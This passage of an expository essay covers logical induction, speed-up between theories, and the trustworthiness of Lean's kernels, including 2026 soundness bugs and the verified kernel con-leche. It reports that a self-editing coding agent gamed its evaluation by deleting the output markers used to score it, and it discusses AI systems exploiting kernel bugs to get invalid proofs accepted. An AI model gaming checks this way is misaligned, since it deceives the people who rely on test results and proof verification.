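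That alone would be easy to achieve. A reasoner could give every sentence probability 0 and change it to 1 when a proof appears. Logical induction does better because its prices can become accurate before any proof appears. Garrabrant and colleagues call the main theorem about this provability induction:

*If an efficient program writes down a sequence of theorems A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on, then Pₙ(Aₙ) tends to 1.*

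The program only has to write the sentences down. The shortest proof of Aₙ may be far too long for anyone to have published it by day n. If the price of Aₙ on day n were below 95 cents for infinitely many n, a trader could buy one share on such a day, wait for the proof, collect at least 5 cents of profit, and repeat. It would never risk more than $1, so it would exploit the market.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy's experience with Srinivasa Ramanujan, who sent him many formulas without proofs. After verifying enough of them, Hardy could reasonably trust later ones that he could not prove.

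If no efficient trader can find a pattern in a series of claims, their prices settle near the fraction of those claims that are true. For example, if the distant digits of π are as unpredictable as they seem, the claim that a particular one is a 7 will be priced at about 10 cents until someone calculates the digit.

### What the reasoner comes to believe about theories

Suppose the reasoner is based on a consistent theory T that contains elementary arithmetic. Garrabrant and colleagues prove these theorems about its prices:

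- **Consistency up to a bound:** For every computable function f, the price on day n of "no proof in T with f(n) or fewer symbols ends in a contradiction" tends to 1.
- **Consistency of another theory up to a bound:** The same is true when U replaces T in that sentence, where U is any consistent theory whose axioms a machine can list. U may be much stronger than T.
- **No certainty about independent sentences:** If T does not prove A, then P∞(A) is less than 1. If T does not refute A, then P∞(A) is greater than 0.

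The theorems about consistency up to a bound follow from provability induction. If U is consistent, no proof in U with f(n) or fewer symbols ends in a contradiction, and T can prove this for each n by checking every string up to that length. The check could take longer than the age of the universe, but a program can quickly write down the sentence to be proved, because it can use the definition of f without calculating f(n). So if ZFC is consistent, a reasoner based on PA comes to expect no contradiction in ZFC within these bounds, even if f grows as fast as the Ackermann function.

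Garrabrant and colleagues call these two theorems "unimpressive" on their own, because a program that assumes every theory is consistent until someone finds a contradiction would also satisfy them. But a logical inductor (a reasoner that meets the criterion) can learn to distrust inconsistent theories before anyone finds the contradiction. If an efficient program lists inconsistent theories U₁, U₂, U₃ and so on, the probability the inductor assigns on day n to "Uₙ is inconsistent" tends to 1, however long the contradictions take to derive.

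The theorem about independent sentences has a short proof. Suppose T does not refute A, but the price of A tends to 0. A trader with $1 buys one share when the price falls below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on. It never spends more than its dollar, but the number of shares it holds grows without limit. Since T never refutes A, it always remains possible that every share pays $1, so the trader exploits the market.

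This theorem applies to Con(PA), the statement that PA is consistent. A reasoner based on PA becomes nearly certain that PA has no contradiction up to each of these growing bounds, but the probability it assigns to Con(PA) does not approach 1. The theorem does not guarantee that this probability is high.

In 1964 Gaifman proposed that a reasoner's belief in a universal statement should approach certainty as the reasoner verifies more and more of the statement's cases. But Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved in 2013 that if a program's probabilities converge to ones that meet this requirement, those limits must either violate a weak form of the ordinary laws of probability or assign 0 or 1 to some sentence that has no proof or refutation. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore gave up Gaifman's requirement.

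Because the reasoner never rules out an independent sentence A, it can still adopt A as an axiom by conditioning, which means replacing its probability for each sentence B with its probability for B given A. The resulting probabilities meet the criterion for T with A added. A reasoner based on PA can therefore move to PA with Con(PA) without starting again. But it can move to PA with not-Con(PA) in the same way, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer the sound choice.

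A stronger version of the theorem covers infinite lists of axioms. Suppose a reasoner starts with pure logic and a membership symbol with no fixed meaning. If ZFC is consistent, the limiting probability that this symbol satisfies all the axioms of ZFC together is greater than 0. Deciding each axiom by an independent coin toss would give a probability of 0.

### Trust in its own future beliefs

Löb's theorem implies that a consistent theory cannot prove every instance of its own soundness schema, "if A is provable, then A". Logical inductors have a weaker form of self-trust. Roughly, a logical inductor's current probability for A, conditional on its later giving A a probability above p, is at least p.

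To state the theorem exactly, let an efficient program write down sentences A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on, and let f(n) be a day after day n that a program can compute in at most a fixed power of f(n) steps. Let pₙ be a probability, which may vary continuously with the prices up to day n, and let δₙ be a positive rational number that an efficient program can calculate. Let wₙ be 0 if the price of Aₙ on day f(n) is pₙ or less, and 1 if it is pₙ + δₙ or more, with a straight line in between. Then

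Eₙ(1(Aₙ) × wₙ) ≥ pₙ × Eₙ(wₙ) − εₙ,

where εₙ tends to 0. Here Eₙ is the reasoner's expected value on day n, and 1(Aₙ) is 1 if Aₙ is true and 0 if it is false. If wₙ could only be 0 or 1, dividing both sides by Eₙ(wₙ) would give the rough version.

The rough version is false for some sentences, which is why the theorem needs a gradual threshold. Let Aₙ be "the price of this sentence on day f(n) will be below 50 cents". Supposing that the price will be 50 cents or more makes Aₙ false, so the reasoner should then give it probability 0. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of Aₙ on day f(n) tends to 50 cents as n grows, and ends up so close that no efficient trader can reliably tell which side it is on. A gradual threshold avoids the problem because it treats prices just above and just below 50 cents almost the same.

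This partly provides the trust that the agents in the previous section needed, because the reasoner can rely on its later conclusions without predicting them. However, the theorem covers the same reasoner's later prices, not a successor with a different design, and logical induction does not choose actions. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, discusses logical induction together with agents that cooperate only if they can prove, using limited computation, that the other agent will cooperate too. Unlike these agents, which either find the proof or do not, a reasoner using logical induction can hold intermediate degrees of belief.

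### Why a stronger theory is worth consulting

PA can settle any statement that a finite calculation settles. A reasoner based on PA may still benefit from consulting ZFC, because ZFC can prove some of these statements with much shorter proofs. Gödel noted this effect, now called speed-up, in 1936. An example is the sentence S, "PA has no proof of this sentence with fewer than a million symbols".

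1. Suppose PA had such a proof. Then S would be false, and PA could verify this by calculation. PA would therefore both prove and refute S, and would be inconsistent.
2. So if PA is consistent, S is true. ZFC can reproduce this reasoning, and it also proves that PA is consistent, so it proves S.
3. PA proves S too, by checking every string with fewer than a million symbols. But because S is true, every proof of S in PA has at least a million symbols.

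Replacing a million with a larger number barely lengthens the ZFC proof, which consists of a fixed proof of Con(PA) and a short argument in which the number appears. The PA proof must contain at least that number of symbols. We can therefore make the gap larger than any computable function of the ZFC proof's length by choosing numbers that a short formula can define.

If ZFC is consistent, a logical inductor based on PA learns to trust ZFC on sentences that a finite calculation could settle. A program can search through proofs in ZFC for n steps and then output the last such sentence it has found a proof of. If ZFC is consistent, all these sentences are true, so PA proves them as well. The program is efficient, so by provability induction the inductor's price for the program's nth output on day n tends to 1.

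The reasoner therefore comes to believe these sentences when it has only the ZFC proof. This search finds a proof with m symbols in a number of steps exponential in m, but the shortest proof in PA may be far longer than that. The reasoner does not need to assume that ZFC is consistent, since its confidence rises because earlier outputs turned out to be correct.

### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how quickly such a record could build trust. Suppose a reasoner based on PA is considering a stronger theory U. It chooses predictions that have short proofs in U, such as that a certain program will output 17 or that a certain large number is prime, and checks each by direct calculation. It starts with even odds that U is sound, and assumes that if U is unsound, each prediction will still be correct with probability 0.9, independently of the others.

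Each correct prediction multiplies the odds against U by 0.9. After fifty, the odds have fallen from 1 to 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, so the probability that U is sound is 1/(1 + 0.005), or about 99.5%.

The assumption of independence is doubtful. If U ever makes a wrong prediction of this kind, it is inconsistent, because it can carry out the same calculations as PA and so also proves the right answer. An inconsistent theory can prove anything, but the proofs that use the contradiction may all be long. If one short proof avoids the contradiction, the next probably will too. Researchers worked for years with one such theory, ZFC with the Exponential Time Hypothesis, until OpenAI's algorithm refuted the hypothesis in October 2026.

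The last column of the table allows for this. It assumes that if U is unsound, there is a 10% chance that no test can detect the fault, in which case U passes them all.

| Correct predictions | Probability that U is sound, if the tests are independent | The same, with a 10% chance of an unreachable fault |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 74% | 71% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 90.5% |
| 200 | Over 99.99% | 90.9% |

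If new axioms might have a fault that one kind of test can't detect, a reasoner soon learns almost nothing from more tests of that kind. It would learn more from testing predictions whose proofs use the axioms in different ways.

The even starting odds are also hard to defend. They come from the principle of indifference, under which we should give equal probabilities to statements we are equally ignorant about. *The Principles of Probability* (2025), which extends formal deduction into an inductive logic, calls the principle "intuitively self-evident, but historically problematic", because it leads to apparent paradoxes.

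For example, the reasoner could assign equal probabilities to three possibilities: that U is sound, that it is consistent but unsound, and that it is inconsistent. Soundness would then start at one third. The tests could not raise this above one half, because a consistent theory passes every test whether or not it is sound. PA with not-Con(PA), for instance, would pass them all.

A logical inductor does not need the 0.9 figure or the assumption of independence, but the theorems about it do not specify how strongly fifty correct predictions support a theory.

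### What the tests leave open

A theory's correct predictions support its consistency, and therefore also the universal arithmetical statements it proves, but they do not show that its claims about sets are true. ZFC with V = L and ZFC with a measurable cardinal contradict each other, yet if both are consistent, no calculation will ever refute a prediction of either. A reasoner could therefore rightly come to trust both theories' predictions about calculations.

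Some arithmetical predictions also cannot be checked in practice, such as I3's prediction that the first row of some Laver table has a period greater than 16. If this is true, PA can prove it by calculation, so its price tends to 1, but the calculation is far too long for anyone to carry out. If it is false but PA cannot refute it, its price tends to a value between 0 and 1.

The guarantees of logical induction are also asymptotic, meaning they describe what happens as the number of days grows without limit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing the prices on finitely many days does not affect whether the criterion holds, so the theorems guarantee nothing about the prices on any particular day. For example, one could set every price to 0 on day 23 without violating the criterion.

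Nor can we calculate in advance how long to wait. Suppose a program could calculate, for every theorem and every margin, a day after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of $1. We could then decide whether T proves any given sentence A, by searching for two things at once:

- a proof of A;
- a day on which the price of A is lower than the program would allow for a theorem.

If T proves A, we eventually find the proof. If T does not prove A, the price of A tends to a limit below $1, so we eventually find such a day. But no program can decide for every sentence whether T proves it, so no program can calculate these waiting times.

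Garrabrant and colleagues do not intend the algorithm for practical use. It is extremely slow, and there is no obvious way to direct it towards a particular question, such as whether a given large cardinal axiom is consistent. They suggest that restricting it to simpler traders and a narrow subject might make it usable, but did not test this.

Their model also leaves out part of how mathematicians assess axioms. Set theorists count a new proof of an old theorem about analytic sets as support for determinacy. General relativity similarly gained support by explaining an irregularity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades. Ordinary probability theory has trouble with such cases, because an ideal reasoner would have taken the old evidence into account from the start. Logical inductors do keep finding new patterns in old data, but only by trying every efficient trader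 in turn. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that this does little to explain how anyone comes up with a good new theory.

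## What machine provers rely on

Logical induction describes a reasoner that learns from experience which theories to trust. The AI systems that proved major theorems in 2026, among them the Riemann hypothesis, had no such decision to make. They wrote their proofs in Lean, whose axioms and rules people had chosen in advance, and a small program called the kernel checked every step. Because of this check, we don't have to trust the AI system that found a proof. We still have to trust that:

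- the formal statement in Lean means what mathematicians take the theorem to mean;
- the kernel applies Lean's rules correctly;
- the compiler that turned the kernel's source code into a running program, and the computer that ran it, made no errors;
- Lean's axioms and rules are consistent or, for some theorems, sound.

### How strong Lean's axioms are

In Lean, every object has a type. A statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. The kernel checks a proof by checking that the object has the claimed type. Types belong to universes. The type of whole numbers belongs to the first universe of ordinary types, that universe belongs to the second, and so on.

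Carneiro proved in 2019 that Lean is consistent if ZFC is consistent together with the axioms "there are at least n inaccessible cardinals" for every whole number n. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) describes the translation of Lean into set theory that the proof uses.

1. Each type becomes a set, and each object of that type becomes a member of the set.
2. A true statement becomes a set with one member, and a false statement becomes the empty set.
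3. Each universe of ordinary types becomes a level Vκ, where κ is inaccessible. Within a universe, Lean can form the type of all functions from one type to another, and can combine a whole family of types into one. The two conditions that define an inaccessible cardinal ensure that Vκ allows the same operations.
4. Lean's rules are all correct under this translation. A proof of 0 = 1 would therefore become a member of the empty set, so there is no such proof.

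A single proof uses only finitely many universes, so it needs only finitely many inaccessible cardinals. Conversely, Benjamin Werner showed in 1997 that a type theory like Lean's can model ZFC with any finite number of inaccessible cardinals. Lean therefore has the same consistency strength as ZFC plus, for each finite n, the axiom that there are n inaccessible cardinals, which is stronger than ZFC alone but weaker than ZFC with a Mahlo cardinal. Carneiro's recent proof that ZF is consistent uses only two universes.

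Theories of equal strength can prove different theorems, as ZFC and ZFC with not-Con(ZFC) do. But Bresolin and Mamino show that Lean and ZFC with the added axioms prove exactly the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers.

Bresolin and Mamino's example is the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. This is not a universal arithmetical statement, so knowing that Lean is consistent would not be enough to trust a Lean proof of it. But people who believe that the inaccessible cardinals exist can trust such a proof, because they know that set theory proves the conjecture too. The main step in their argument is showing that "whole number" means the same in both systems. This needs proof because Lean can also construct models of ZFC that contain spurious whole numbers.

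Inaccessible cardinals had entered ordinary mathematics long before Lean. In the 1960s Alexander Grothendieck introduced universes, which are sets closed under the usual operations of set theory, so that he could treat collections such as "all groups" as mathematical objects. The uncountable universes are exactly the levels Vκ with κ inaccessible. Grothendieck's school assumed that every set belongs to a universe. This implies that every ordinal has an inaccessible cardinal above it, which is more than Lean needs.

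The original proof of Fermat's Last Theorem relied on this machinery, but Lean users in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025) point out that the theorem can be proved with much less, and that many people suspect PA is enough. The universes seem to be a convenience. Most Lean proofs also use few universes. Jason Rute said in the Zulip Chat Archive (2024) that no proof in Mathlib, Lean's main library, used more than about four levels. Someone uneasy about inaccessible cardinals can therefore count how many a particular theorem uses.

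### A false proof that two kernels accepted

Carneiro writes in *Lean4Lean* that while the previous version of Lean was in use, nobody reported a bug that let its kernel accept a false theorem. For the current version, Lean 4, the developers added features to make the kernel faster, and some of these contained mistakes. By the summer of 2026, AI models had become good at finding such mistakes. On July 22 the developers fixed a bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean's release notes (2026).

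Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. Lean's official kernel accepted the disproof, and so did a slightly outdated version of nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey had written in a different programming language.

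The disproof was not valid. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explains the failure in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (August 1, 2026). The official kernel omitted a check on one part of certain complicated definitions. Nanoda made that check but omitted a different one, a mistake its developer had corrected only a week earlier. The disproof exploited both mistakes. Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, and the developers had a fix ready within an hour. With help from OpenAI, they then found several more mistakes in the official kernel, all of which nanoda would have caught. A wider search in August led to more fixes and a second postmortem.

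The computer scientist Lawrence Paulson wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (July 30, 2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura's report about nanoda described several such cases. But a deliberate search for bugs had turned up those errors, and no one had been relying on the false theorems they allowed.

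Independent kernels give good protection against accidents. If each of two kernels wrongly accepts one invalid proof in a thousand, and their failures are unrelated, both will accept only one in a million. This calculation does not apply to an AI system searching for anything the kernels will accept, because it needs only one invalid proof that gets past both. Lean's reference manual therefore groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberate attempts to mislead. So far the danger is mostly theoretical. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, had not seen an agent try to exploit a kernel bug unless someone had asked it to (Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*).

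Different kernels may also fail in the same way. Carneiro's own kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official one because he had copied that part of its design.

Paulson would prefer a smaller kernel than Lean's, which has built-in rules for complicated kinds of definition. In systems such as HOL Light, users derive the same definitions from a few basic principles, so a mistake in the derivation code cannot lead to a contradiction. Paulson admits that deriving them is tedious and that his own system, Isabelle, has had bugs too.

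### A kernel with a consistency proof

Breitner concluded that Lean needed a kernel proven never to accept a false theorem. His first attempt, a checker that justified each of its steps in set theory as it ran, was too slow. His next was con-leche, which Lean's developers began distributing in October 2026. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude wrote this kernel in Lean and proved it consistent, under Breitner's close supervision.

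The theorem is that every collection of definitions and theorems that con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, along the lines of Carneiro's translation. Since 0 = 1 is false in any such model, con-leche never accepts a proof of it.

This depends on the assumption that the set theory behind the model is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable. Con-leche can check ordinary Lean proofs, so if Lean could prove without one that con-leche never accepts 0 = 1, it would come very close to proving its own consistency. Carneiro expects the same limit to apply to lean4lean.

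The proof of the theorem also needed checking, which the official kernel did. This is less circular than it looks, because a bug in the official kernel would matter only if Claude's proof happened to exploit it, and anyone can run the same proof through other kernels. Having con-leche check the proof of its own consistency would help little, since a program that accepted everything would accept that proof too.

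Under these conditions, the theorem rules out programming mistakes in con-leche, including in cases nobody thought to test. Carneiro points out that testing is weak here because soundness bugs are rare and tend to occur where the programmer never considered that anything could go wrong. The theorem also strengthens the case for Lean's rules. Carneiro's 2019 proof did not directly cover some features that Lean 4 added later, and one of its technical lemmas turned out to be wrong, although the consistency result did not depend on it.

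This does not make checking slower. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib, about 2.5 million lines, with 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel. It was one of the checkers people used when Alpöge published the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

The theorem is about con-leche's source code, so it doesn't protect against errors in the compiler that turns that code into a running program, or in Lean's runtime. The runtime is supporting code that handles things like memory and very large numbers. kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* (April 2026) described a memory error in the runtime that affected every version of Lean 4.

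Breitner therefore had an AI system translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, and used a verification tool to prove that the translation follows the same algorithm. The result, con-ron, uses a different compiler and runtime. If both kernels accept a proof, a compiler fault is unlikely to be the reason, since both compilers would need to have the same fault.

### Earlier provers that checked themselves

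Logicians had found several ways to verify a prover with its own help before con-leche. In 2006 John Harrison studied HOL Light, whose kernel has only about 400 lines. Harrison could not hope to prove HOL Light consistent in HOL Light, so he proved two nearby results about a detailed model of its core:

- HOL Light proves that it would be consistent without its axiom of infinity;
- HOL Light with an additional axiom, asserting that a much larger infinite set exists, proves that HOL Light itself is consistent.

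An ordinary mistake in the kernel's design would make both results hard to obtain, because most such mistakes would also show up in the version without infinity. Con-leche's theorem resembles the result with the additional axiom.

Jared Davis took a different approach in 2009 with a prover called Milawa. It starts with a very simple proof checker, which is easy to inspect but needs enormously long proofs. The user then writes a more powerful checker that accepts shorter proofs, and the existing one verifies that whatever the new one accepts also has a proof in the original system. The new checker can then replace the existing one, and the process repeats. Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent this, because Milawa proves only that each new checker adds no theorems to the old ones, not that the theorems are true. Magnus Myreen and Davis later used another prover to show that Milawa is sound down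 to the machine code that runs it. Candle, a verified version of HOL Light, also comes with a verified compiler.

To rely on a successor's conclusions, an agent needs more than this. It has to infer A from "A has a proof", and the Löbian obstacle prevents it from doing so in general within its own theory. In 2015 Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented this step in the prover HOL4 by assuming that a large cardinal exists. They used the cardinal to construct a model of HOL4's logic inside HOL4, and showed how to ensure that A means the same in the model as outside it. If A has a proof, it is true in the model, and therefore true. They also extended the method, aiming at systems that replace their own programs, by assuming an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals. In these results, the machine's grounds for relying on its successor are only as strong as our reasons for believing that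 the cardinals exist.

### Self-improvement without proof

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a self-improving machine based on proof, called the Gödel machine. It starts with axioms that describe its own program, hardware, environment and goal. It may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite will serve the goal better than continuing to search for alternatives. The proof is only as reliable as the axioms about the environment, and nobody knows how to write those down outside very simple settings. It is also extremely hard to prove that a change to a complicated program is beneficial.

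In 2025, Jenny Zhang and colleagues dropped the requirement of proof. Their Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that edits its own source code, while the language model it uses stays the same. It tests each new version on programming tasks and keeps an archive of versions to build on. Over 80 rounds, its success rate on a set of real software problems rose from 20% to 50%.

Tests can show that one version of a system does better than another on the tasks in the test, but a system that optimizes its score may raise it without doing what the tester wanted. This happened when Zhang and colleagues asked a system to stop its agents from claiming to have used tools they had not used, and measured this with special markers in the agents' output. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers.

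Claude's work on con-leche is closer to Schmidhuber's proposal, since a proof accompanied the new program. The proof was possible because a precise theorem expressed most of what people want from a kernel, whereas nobody has a comparable definition of a better coding agent.

### Proving the wrong statement

A Lean proof can likewise meet every formal requirement without proving what people wanted to know. According to its reference manual, Lean can show that a statement has a proof "but not whether it is the intended statement".

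Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a simple example, a Lean statement that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. It looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake would soon come to light, since nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous because it can go unnoticed.

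Sometimes the formal statement covers less than the paper it accompanies. OpenAI's October release included Lean code for about 290 results, and in around 38 cases the code did not state the main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but someone who heard only that Lean had checked the paper could easily be misled.

Stating a theorem in advanced mathematics can require thousands of lines of definitions. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem that every such group belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions in an AI-written library. In mid-November, Xena reported no known case of anyone carefully checking the definitions of the exceptional groups, and described the proof by Axiom's system as the best evidence that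 the statement was right.

This is Russell's regressive method applied to definitions. If the code defined one of the exceptional groups wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. The proof is therefore good evidence against that kind of mistake. But it would not reveal a definition so broad that it added extra groups to the list, because they would only make the theorem easier to prove. To find such a mistake, people have to read the definitions or prove other known facts from them.

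### Which faults more checking can find

Different checks protect against different faults. The table compares a second kernel with con-leche's theorem.

| Fault | Would a second kernel reveal it? | Does con-leche's theorem rule it out? |
|---|---|---|
| The formal statement is not the intended one | No | No |
| The kernel's code contains a mistake | Usually, unless the second kernel has a mistake that lets the same proof through | Yes, for con-leche |
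| The compiler or the computer makes an error | Usually, if the second kernel uses a different compiler and computer | No |
| Lean's axioms are inconsistent | No | No |

Running the same calculation on different computers has exposed hardware faults. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely found that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided incorrectly, after sums involving twin primes came out differently on a Pentium than on older machines.

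Nothing similar works for the axioms. The 36 kernels in the Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection, are all meant to implement the same logic. If that logic is inconsistent, every correct kernel will accept a proof of 0 = 1, and the assumption behind con-leche's theorem is false. Confidence in the axioms must therefore come from the kinds of evidence that support large cardinals generally.

For Lean, this evidence is comparatively strong. Set-theoretic reflection gives some intrinsic reason to believe in inaccessible cardinals. They also remain inaccessible in the constructible universe L, where mathematicians would probably have found a contradiction by now.

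The bug hunts of 2026 add a little to this. People and AI systems searched hard for ways to prove a contradiction in Lean, and de Moura traced the Collatz disproof to the kernel's code rather than to the rules it was supposed to apply. But they were looking for programming mistakes, and finding a contradiction in the axioms might require a new mathematical idea, as Kunen's refutation of Reinhardt's axiom did.

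Lean's success in reproducing known mathematics is weaker evidence for its axioms than it may seem. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) argue in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* that logicians designed formal systems to capture the proofs that mathematicians already accepted. If so, the agreement is partly by design and does not independently support the axioms. Weatherall and Wolfson also deny that formal correctness is what makes a proof valuable to mathematicians, though such correctness may be enough for someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true.

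People can also reduce how much they need to assume. Bresolin and Mamino suggest that software could translate Lean proofs about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers into proofs in set theory, which an unrelated system could check. The translated proof would still use inaccessible cardinals wherever the original needed them. A proof in HOL Light would not use them, because HOL Light's logic is weaker than ZFC. If that logic were inconsistent, ZFC and Lean would be too, so someone with a HOL Light proof of a theorem can believe it without trusting Lean's axioms.
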